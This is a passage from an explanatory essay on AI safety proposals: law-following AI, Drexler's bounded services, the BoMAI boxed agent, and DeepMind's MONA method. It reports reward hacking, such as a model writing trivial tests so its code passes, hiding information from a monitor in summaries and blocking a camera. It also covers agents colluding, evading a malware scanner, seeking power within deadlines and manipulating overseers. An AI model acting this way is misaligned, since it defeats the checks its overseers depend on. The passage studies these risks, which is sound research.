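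Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards. They consider this more realistic than building a single AI that impartially serves humanity. No company has an incentive to build such an AI, and it would concentrate enormous power. A limited set of constraints is also easier to learn than everyone's preferences, and people can argue about principles without understanding how developers train a model.

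### Law-following AI

Laws are norms that governments have already negotiated and written down. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that language models can now read and reason about ordinary statutes with some reliability. Many legal scholars had expected that programmers would have to translate any law for machines into code. The paper proposes that AI agents should serve their principals, the people they work for, but refuse to break the law for them. An agent would treat the law as a side constraint, a limit on how it may pursue a goal, rather than weigh the law against the goal.

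O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and treat the law as one more risk to manage. A henchman avoids crimes that the authorities are likely to detect and trace back to its principal, but commits others whenever it expects them to benefit its principal. They worry most about governments using henchmen, because human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders and replacing them would remove that protection.

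Their proposal is modest in scope. They care most about constitutional law, core criminal law and basic rules against injuring others, and are unsure which other laws an agent should follow. They would also consider letting it take some legal risks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

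The main argument for law over other ethical standards is that law is more legitimate. In 2024, after Google had tried to make Gemini's images more varied, Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics on users. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democracy people have better reason to accept limits that their elected representatives enacted.

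But existing law doesn't apply to machines. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it, because legal duties bind only persons. He and his colleagues propose that legislatures give AI agents duties without rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others must still follow the law themselves. Courts would also have to decide what it means for a machine to intend something, because many crimes require intent.

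*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the further difficulty that an action may be harmless when people do it but harmful when many fast machines do. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get round the rules that stop people manipulating markets. AI that obeyed every existing law could still cause this kind of harm, so legislators might have to change the law as well.

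O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the law by default. An agent that does exactly what its principal wants will break the law if the principal wants it to. Even if the principal is honest, current training methods don't strongly guarantee that the agent will do what the principal intends. Agents from more than one company exceeded their authorised scope in 2026.

### Looking for the nearest permitted plan

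A capable system may keep to its norms and still defeat their purpose. If it has a goal and a list of forbidden actions, it can search for the best plan the list allows, which may differ only slightly from a forbidden one. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about penalising an agent for deception. One commenter on Shah's proposal imagined a society in which people may say whatever they like and try to be interesting. Among humans, this norm produces mostly tolerable conversation, but a much more skilful machine might find a sequence of words that people can't stop attending to.

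Shah thought such loopholes were very likely if the norms were fixed in advance, but that the approach might work if the norms could change as fast as the machine changed the world. Zhi-Xuan answers the problem differently, arguing that a norm includes its implied terms. Almost every job comes with limits on seeking power, even if nobody has written them down, and a system that learns those limits would avoid many loopholes. It could also keep track of several interpretations of a rule and ask people when those interpretations conflict.

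These replies help most when the system isn't searching hard for loopholes. The system has learned only an estimate of the implied terms, and a strong search will tend to exploit the errors in that estimate, as with the delivery robot. So norm-following doesn't remove the danger of goal-directed behaviour if a strong maximiser still chooses among the permitted plans.

### Changing, disputed and bad norms

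Even a system that infers norms perfectly could be following ones that no longer suit the world. Human norms are suited to agents with human habits and abilities. A critic of Zhi-Xuan's approach doubted that human rules would work in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses studied humans carefully. Zhi-Xuan answered that for some time AI will mostly help people with existing jobs, where existing norms apply or need only small extensions, and that this would leave time to adjust the rest. Zhi-Xuan conceded that the objection becomes much stronger if machines take over most of the economy quickly. Under Zhi-Xuan's proposal, AI systems could suggest new norms and point out contradictions in old ones, but people would make the decisions.

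Disagreement between groups is a problem for any way of deciding what AI should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people will agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where one group's AI has little effect on anyone else, each group can use its own system without agreeing with the others. Where groups haven't reached an agreement, a system could follow the norms that people would accept after fair negotiation. But somebody has to define what counts as fair, and the parties may disagree about that too. The approach is weakest when one group's AI could seriously harm another and the stronger group has little reason to negotiate.

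A majority can also agree on something unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and that if most raters miss an insult to a minority, a model trained on their ratings will probably miss it too. They suggest giving more weight, or in some cases a veto, to the people a rule could harm. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law can permit immoral actions and sometimes requires them. Law-following agents would refuse an official's illegal order, but they would protect people much less from a government that could rewrite the law first.

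### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

If an AI treats breaking a norm as a penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh it, so designers may prefer to make some prohibitions absolute. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), Mitchell Barrington argued that forbidding certain acts, however much good they would do, could help prevent the worst outcomes and make systems easier to correct.

But absolute prohibitions give odd results when an agent can't be sure what its actions will do. Suppose a driverless ambulance must never kill a pedestrian. Every journey carries some risk of doing so, so a rule that forbids any risk at all would prevent the ambulance from ever driving. Its designers might instead forbid any action with a risk above one in a million. If each journey carries a risk of 0.8 in a million, the ambulance may make two journeys if it decides on them one at a time, but it may not plan both together,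 because their combined risk is about 1.6 in a million. Whether the rule permits the journeys therefore depends on whether the software treats them as one action or two.

The designers could give the ambulance a fixed allowance of risk for the whole year, but it would stop work once it had used this up, even if a patient nearby was dying. They could also return to a very large penalty for each death, which handles small risks sensibly but lets a large enough benefit justify killing someone. The same choice arises in the law-following proposal, which is one reason to let agents take some legal risks.

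The problem is smaller when the rule prohibits an act by the agent rather than an outcome. An ambulance driver can't guarantee that nobody will step in front of the vehicle, but an AI asked to design a biological weapon can always refuse. A rule against knowingly helping leaves the AI a permitted option, as long as it can recognise the request. It may not recognise the request if someone splits the work into a hundred harmless-looking questions, each with a small chance of being part of a weapon project. The AI then faces the same problem as the driver, because refusing every question with any such chance would mean refusing to teach biology.

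## Superintelligence as bounded services, from 2019

The last proposal on Shah's 2019 list was a collection of AI services, each working for a limited time. Eric Drexler, an engineer with a background in nanotechnology, worked out this idea in documents he shared between 2016 and 2018. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published them as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

Drexler thought that writers on AI risk had modelled advanced AI on people, imagining one mind that learns, plans and acts, even when they used the abstract language of rational agents. Shah summarises the core idea of *Reframing Superintelligence* as looking at how people develop AI now and following that path forward, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. Drexler expected the path to lead to "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), which together could do any task, including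 developing new services.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's favourite example is translation. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a translator as a mathematical function that takes in a string of characters and returns another. Knowledge of chemistry helps in translating a chemistry textbook well, and translating a novel requires some understanding of human motives. A translator could therefore encode more knowledge of the world than any person has and still have nothing to do once it has finished the page. Other services are agents in the ordinary sense. A driverless car, for example, plans and acts, but its task ends when it arrives.

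### Learning and competence

Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with the ability to solve problems, because the two nearly always occur together in people. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve those problems.

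Machine learning already separates learning a task from performing it. Once developers have trained a network, they can freeze it and copy it to as many machines as they like. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning receives no reward when it plays a customer, and it plays just as well. Developers can also pool experience. If one driver would meet an odd road layout once in ten years, a fleet of 100,000 cars would meet it about 27 times a day. The manufacturer can train a new version on all of those encounters, test it and send it to every car.

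This matters for safety because a frozen system is the same one its developers tested. It can't acquire new aims through experience, as an agent that keeps learning might. But freezing doesn't remove a bad aim learned in training, and a frozen system that reads its own notes can still change its behaviour.

### Faster research without a self-improving agent

Drexler thought that automating AI research was a more direct route to explosive improvement than the older picture of one machine that keeps rewriting itself. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research. These tasks include designing networks, writing training algorithms, building tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers had automated parts of the search for better network designs.

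Explosive improvement doesn't require an agent that wants to improve. Suppose that one service looks for better training methods, another tests them, and a third uses the successful ones to build the next generation of all three. Each system stays as it is until a new one replaces it. To use invented numbers, if the first research cycle takes ten months and each later cycle takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the eleventh takes about a month. If the trend could continue for ever, all the cycles together would take 50 months.

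Drexler thought people could supervise this process without slowing it down. They would set its objectives and watch its output from outside the loop, getting closely involved only when developers turned the results into products. This is reasonable when the research produces a slightly better algorithm. It becomes harder when a new generation arrives every month, because people have less time to find out what it can do.

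### Many services and one utility function

Drexler accepts that a single service may satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but he thinks this means very little, since a system that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices. He also argues from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that if almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one page.

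A group of such systems needn't maximise anything. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each service ranks the plans consistently, but the group's preferences are circular, so no utility function over the three plans describes them. Services can also compete or criticise each other's work, which Drexler regards as useful to the client, and the client can consult one service without the others.

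The argument shows that a system of services need not act as a single maximiser, but such a system still might, depending largely on how people connect the services.

### Planning a vaccine programme

Soares had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody runs medical research as one task. Laboratories, funders, reviewers, doctors and regulators do different parts of it, and he proposed automating the parts. The law already requires human oversight of many of those parts.

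A health ministry that wants a vaccine against a new virus might start by asking several planning services for proposals. They compete, and other services look for faults in what they propose. With invented figures, the ministry might receive this:

| Plan | Months to first doses | Cost | Expected protection | Critics' main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing vaccine | 10 | £300m | 60% | Protection may fade within a year |
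| Develop a two-dose vaccine | 16 | £500m | 85% | Rural clinics lack the cold storage |
| Develop it at a single factory | 18 | £550m | 85% | Slower and dearer than the plan above |
| Develop it with a shorter safety trial | 12 | £400m | 85% | The trial could miss a rare side effect |

The third plan can be discarded because the second is at least as good in every respect. People choose between the remaining plans, which involve trade-offs. They don't have to write down how much a month of delay is worth in side effects, and no service has to guess it. If they choose the second plan, separate services carry out its steps. One has £2 million and six weeks to recruit trial volunteers, and another has a month to find cold storage. A service that runs out of time or money returns what it has done. Monitoring services report the results, and the ministry may revise or cancel the plan.

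This design gives the planners an opportunity to manipulate the ministry. Suppose a plan would save 100,000 lives, and has a 40 per cent chance of adoption if described honestly but a 90 per cent chance if exaggerated. If developers reward planners for the number of lives their advice saves, the honest description scores 40,000 on average and the exaggerated one 90,000. Drexler suggests scoring each plan by what would happen if the client adopted it. Both descriptions then score 100,000, so the planner gains nothing by exaggerating.

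Drexler's argument assumes that a plan's wording doesn't affect the circumstances in which the client accepts it. Suppose a plan would save 100,000 lives in a mild outbreak and 20,000 in a severe one, and both are equally likely. If the ministry would adopt the plan in either case, its score is the average, 60,000. If the planner words it so that the ministry adopts it only in a mild outbreak, it scores 100,000, although the plan is no better. The agent that built a mechanical arm to press its own shutdown button exploited the same kind of calculation. Developers could avoid this by estimating the plan's result for a fixed mixture of outbreaks, whatever the ministry would do. Drexler also concedes that in a competitive market, the advisers that attract the most clients may be the most seductive.

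### The long-term aim

Shah described a smaller version of this arrangement, with a planner and executors that each work for an hour, to answer a reader who asked why someone couldn't just connect a few services and get an agent. If the vaccine programme ran without a break for sixteen months, it would need about 11,700 executors, one after another, each with a task lasting no more than an hour.

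The aim of producing a vaccine would remain in the ministry's request and in the written plan. Shah thought it would be wrong to say that the system itself had a long-term goal, because its direction depended on what somebody asked the planner to do. He admitted that this didn't clearly solve any major problem. Another reader doubted that Drexler would accept such a broad request, since Drexler seemed to want people to break up a task like curing cancer before giving any of it to a machine.

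If the ministry loses interest, nobody starts the next executor and the programme stops, which is a real difference from an agent whose goal is to produce the vaccine. But the ministry will probably find it tedious to approve 11,700 steps, and someone may write a short script that starts each executor automatically. The plan might also include a step such as "store copies of this plan where nobody can delete them", because an interrupted programme produces no vaccine. An executor would carry out that step within its hour, just as it would order test tubes. The stored plan and the script can then supply much of the persistence that the separate parts lack.

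### The system as an agent

Drexler acknowledged that agent-like behaviour could emerge from interacting services, and he thought the conditions for avoiding it needed more study. He expected systems of services to show something like Bostrom's convergent subgoals even if no part planned to pursue them. Owners keep useful software and delete software that breaks itself, so the surviving programs tend to preserve themselves. Useful services also attract money and computers. Drexler compared these tendencies to those of an economy, which accumulates resources without having a will. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because economies are hard to steer and can't be switched off.

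Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he wrote that he thought an agent was most likely to appear at the top level, where something has to combine the services for each new task. A service that did this well would need a broad understanding of the world and might need to follow complicated plans for as long as they took. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this top-level service into bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well the divided version would perform.

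Companies may also remove people from decisions. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, her company has little reason to keep her. Its owners could connect the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed with Ngo that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, though. In his view, speed matters most in tactical choices such as steering a missile, whereas people can make strategy slowly and plan fast responses in advance. The United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for a counterstrike within minutes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Leaders could therefore stay in charge in most situations with little disadvantage. Whether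 companies would accept even a small disadvantage depends on the commercial pressure for autonomy.

### Would integrated agents work better?

Ngo's main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He gave the writing of his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote. That impression drew on conversations, reading and years of background knowledge, and it changed during the writing. He couldn't see how to divide this work between an understanding service and a writing service.

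Ngo accepted that a powerful system might have parts. He doubted that people could specify what each part should do, because networks that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming systems with hand-designed structures. Calling each lobe of a human brain a service wouldn't make brains safe. He also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it might be more efficient for engineers to build those faculties once, in a single system that learned new tasks quickly.

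Drexler answered that complex tasks have a structure whether or not anyone can see it. An agent that designs spacecraft has to interpret requests, generate designs and test them, and putting those steps inside one network only hides them. If separate systems do the steps, people can test each one and replace those that fail. He didn't object to training a network as a whole for a particular task, but he couldn't see how one reward could train a system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis together.

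Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything. But he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, so he thought CAIS described the early stages of advanced AI better than the period that worried him most.

### Misuse and collusion

Bounded services do what their clients ask, even when those clients want to do harm. Drexler listed this among the risks of his model, along with services that please people while harming them, such as addictive games. A service that develops services could also develop the dangerous agents that his design avoids, and he thought people would probably build such agents unless someone actively prevented it. He hoped that people would by then have superintelligent services for defence.

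The design also depends on critics that don't collude with the planners. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile. It is hardest when there are many systems with different training and opposed tasks, when a single defector can expose it, and when no system retains information from earlier rounds or has much information about the others. Developers have ordinary reasons to set up systems this way, because varied critics find more mistakes.

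The protection that several critics offer depends heavily on their variety. Suppose each critic has a 20 per cent chance of letting a harmful plan through. If five critics fail independently, all five will miss the plan about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it in one case out of five, even without intending to collude.

### Drexler's revisions after language models

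Drexler returned to the report in 2023. He thought its abstract model of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. Instead, one general model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to each role with further training or just a prompt. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

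This preserved the idea of services but weakened two of his arguments for it. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but he now wrote that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut this argument. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

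The report had also relied on training to remove every ability that a task didn't need. Drexler had joked that the components of a research system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But a language model that handles customer complaints may still know how to write malicious software. Drexler found that language models could be intelligent without having goals of their own, but he called it "far from reassuring" that they could readily play the part of a system that had them, including one with plans for world conquest.

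He also found some support for his position. Language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, so learning and competence seemed even more separable than before. They could also predict what people would approve of or object to, and other systems could consult those predictions before acting, as he had hoped in 2019. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly or with bad intentions.

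Some readers still thought that powerful single agents had advantages he had missed. One argued that they would react faster than a group of services in a conflict between AI systems, so people would need friendly agents for protection. The same reader added that a person who wants more money might prefer an agent that could earn it without supervision, regardless of what was best for the economy.

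### Do bounded tasks produce convergent subgoals?

In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through organisations. Competing models draft plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out limited tasks. He claims that bounded tasks don't produce convergent instrumental goals. A system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget has no open-ended objective, and optimising its work means using fewer resources. Because the plans include ways to revise them, he thinks the problem of corrigibility doesn't arise.

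Drexler accepts that the classic arguments are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he denies that high capability requires such goals. Evolution favoured animals that preserved themselves, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks.

Suppose the service that has six weeks to recruit volunteers scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. It has a 95 per cent chance of success with its own computers, and a 99 per cent chance if it also takes over some of the hospital's. Even with the deadline, its expected score is higher if it takes the computers, and if it avoids shutdown until the six weeks are up. Subtracting 0.1 for using extra computers lowers the expected score for taking them to 0.89, so the service leaves them alone. But if the scoring software doesn't count the hospital's computers, the expected score for taking them is 0.99 again.

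A deadline therefore removes the reasons to seek power that would be useful only after it has passed, but the system may still have reasons to break a rule before then. In 2019, Drexler wrote that optimisation tends to reduce risk if the objective is bounded and also penalises resource use and side effects. His later claim omits the penalties and is too strong without them, but including them brings back some of the old difficulty, because somebody has to list the side effects. Bounds that the service can't change, such as a spending limit enforced by the bank, are more dependable than penalties in its score.

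The example also assumes that the service pursues only its assigned task. Training a network on rewards limited to a single episode might not produce such a service. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler lists reward hacking and systems that only appear to share their developers' aims among the risks that remain. He regards them as problems for engineers and governments, not inevitable results of capability.

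### Agent products in 2026

Drexler thinks current products are moving in his direction because they combine several components and organise them around tasks. Coding agents are a good test of this because they do long pieces of work for a client. *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* is OpenAI's guide to its coding agent Codex, written for the earlier model GPT-5.2-Codex. It recommends having the agent keep a detailed design document for a large task and update it during the work. The user can read the document to check the approach before a long implementation begins. A plan very similar to the guide's enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

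The written plan and the chance to inspect it would fit easily into the vaccine programme. But here the same agent writes the plan and carries it out, so the main check between those two steps is the person who reads the plan. She may approve it after only a glance, and the agent can then work for seven hours. The updated document also lets the agent carry lessons from one part of the job to the next without retraining, so the line between learning and competence is less sharp in practice than Drexler drew it.

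A coding job that takes all day is still a bounded task. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani distinguishes work that runs for hours or days from what he calls persistent agency, in which an agent keeps an identity that outlasts any single task. An agent that runs for days could still be one of Drexler's services, but an agent that keeps its identity between tasks can store aims that did not come from any of those tasks.

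## Training that ignores later effects, from 2019

A service with a deadline still has reasons to seize resources before time runs out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) described an agent that has no reason to seek power in the outside world, before or after its deadline. The agent maximises only the reward in its current episode, and it spends that episode in a sealed room from which it can't affect anything outside.

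BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is an agent that runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. By the time the agent's output can affect the outside world, the agent has already received all the reward that counts toward its objective.

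Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent usually earns 0.8 a step. At step 60 it finds a way to persuade the operator to go out and build something that would give it control of the world. An ordinary reinforcement learner that expects rewards for the rest of its life would have a strong incentive to do this, because it could set its own reward to the maximum and keep people from interfering. BoMAI would lose the 32 points it expected from the last 40 steps and get nothing in return.

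The room has to be very well sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a design in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and concrete. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus, though they consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

### What the theorem assumes

BoMAI has to learn how the room works. It starts with a very large collection of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards from its actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This happens more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor, so it becomes rarer over time.

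Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. They assume that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

Safety is harder to prove, because the agent could be wrong about what its reward is. It could model the reward as the number the operator enters, or as the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer. These models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so the agent can't tell from experience which is right. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the cell.

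The solution is to give models a lower starting probability if they need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells has its starting probability multiplied by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. The memory-cell model has to keep track of the outside world while it works out the episode's rewards. The other model can model the outside world after the episode, when memory use isn't penalised. If β is 0.5 and the memory-cell model needs 20 extra cells, it starts out about a million times less probable, other things being equal. This ratio stays the same as long as the two models make the same predictions.

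Informally, the theorem is that if the penalty is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly reach a point after which it always plans with harmless models. In a harmless model, nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward for the current episode. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for this from ten agents on a public leaderboard, where larger simulated environments tended to go with larger neural networks, but this is far from enough to establish the assumption. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

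The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach that point. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A heavier penalty might also slow the agent's learning, because it makes the true model less probable compared with wrong models that use less memory. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusion and also calls the design impractical.

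An agent with no goals outside the room may still give bad answers, because it earns reward for convincing the operator. Its answers will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct one. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. They worry more that the agent might threaten the operator with some disaster outside, but they argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That seems right for an open threat, but an operator who believes a faulty answer will act on it after leaving, and the agent has no incentive to influence what happens then.

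### Rewarding one step at a time

A sealed room suits questions whose answers a person can judge immediately, but it is no use for an agent that has to browse the web or run a business. In January 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Rohin Shah proposed using training to shorten the agent's horizon instead. They call their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025).

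They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on the measured reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Some hacks take a single step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because an early step can interfere with how people evaluate a later one.

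Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a_i in state s_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all later steps j, E means the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. Myopic training drops the sum and keeps only r(s_i, a_i). An agent trained this way has no incentive to prepare for later steps, which rules out good preparations along with bad ones. MONA therefore adds a second reward:

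r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without checking what the action leads to. MONA thus trains something like Christiano's approval-directed agent.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. Trivial tests are slightly worse as tests but much easier to pass. With invented numbers, the rewards might be:

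| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total under ordinary training | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Total for the first step under MONA | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests, while MONA favours thorough ones. With these numbers, dropping the later reward would be enough to make the agent choose thorough tests, but only by 0.9 to 0.8. If trivial tests earned 0.95 instead, a myopic agent would also need the approval to choose thorough ones. Adding approval to ordinary training wouldn't be enough, because both options would then total 1.9.

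Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the two methods as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward used to evaluate the action in training. In ordinary training, the action affects the present state and, through it, every later state, and each of these states affects a reward used to evaluate the action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all the states s_i, …, s_T and all the rewards r_i, …, r_T, where T is the last step. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state s_i and the two present rewards, because later rewards aren't used to evaluate its action, even though the action still affects later states.

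In the example, a MONA agent gains nothing by making the program easier to pass, but it does gain by making the overseer overrate its tests, since the overseer's approval is one of its immediate rewards. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, not what the trained network will try to do.

The method doesn't require anyone to recognise the hack. Suppose an agent learning to make money online discovers that it can send people ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training against the scanner may teach the agent to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA wouldn't teach this, even if the overseer had never thought of compression, because compressing the code wouldn't make the step look more useful.

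### Three experiments

The example with the tests is based on an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, on 649 programming problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The model wrote ten tests for each problem and then a program. A fixed copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer, which left it room to improve. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and gave both methods the same rewards.

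After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that just returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did much better on tests it hadn't written. It had also tried trivial tests, but training didn't reinforce them.

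The set-up made cheating unusually attractive. The reward for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Passing every test was worth 1, while the length penalty on a typical program was between 0.2 and 1.0, so a very short program that passed trivial tests was close to the best possible result. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two methods, but we can't infer from this experiment how often ordinary training would produce such hacks elsewhere.

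In another two-step experiment, the model summarised a case and then made a decision about it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide information from a monitor in the summary and use that information in the decision, whereas MONA did not.

The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a much simpler agent on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to deliver only one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both. If delivering one box takes 8 moves and blocking the camera and delivering both takes 20, the intended plan earns 0.92 and the other earns 1.80.

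Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn the trick, but it became more likely to as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent learned the trick. Designers of a real system, though, wouldn't know how many steps the hack they feared would take.

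They repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data they released, the network cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it cheated in 0.0 per cent and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent. MONA also corrected a network that started out cheating every time, and this took about as many steps as training a new one.

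The approval behind these results in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, and they had to lengthen the horizon to get good performance. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

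The team also had two agents compete in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning with tiny bids. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but settled on honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA. Because no collusion lasted under ordinary training, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

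### Where the approval comes from

The more the approval depends on what actually happens after an action, the more MONA resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. In the safest version, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves of an action if it would help. This is very restrictive, since the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the work. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish in the real world and bases the approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

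They tested a case in between, using the task with the hidden information. A frozen copy of the model made the decision after each summary, and they used its score as the approval. The model soon learned to write summaries that influenced the copy in the same hidden way. Removing the link between the model and its own later steps didn't help, because the model could coordinate with the copy instead.

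Handing the prediction to better forecasters can also go wrong. If the overseer sets up a prediction market, the traders may notice a hack, correctly predict that it will score well, and raise the approval for it without telling anyone why.

Heath, an independent researcher, tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

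This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has hardly learned to move boxes won't have learned to block a camera either. Heath attributes the result to too little training. His classifier also needed examples of the hack, whereas MONA is appealing largely because nobody has to know what the hack looks like. His figures for the perfect approval come from data the original team released, so they confirm the published result but don't independently repeat the neural-network training.

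### Costs and remaining risks

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and how much useful ability it gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always picks the best action by the expert's standards, which the expert may not always do. But a MONA agent is unlikely to learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. For example, it would have been very unlikely to learn the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

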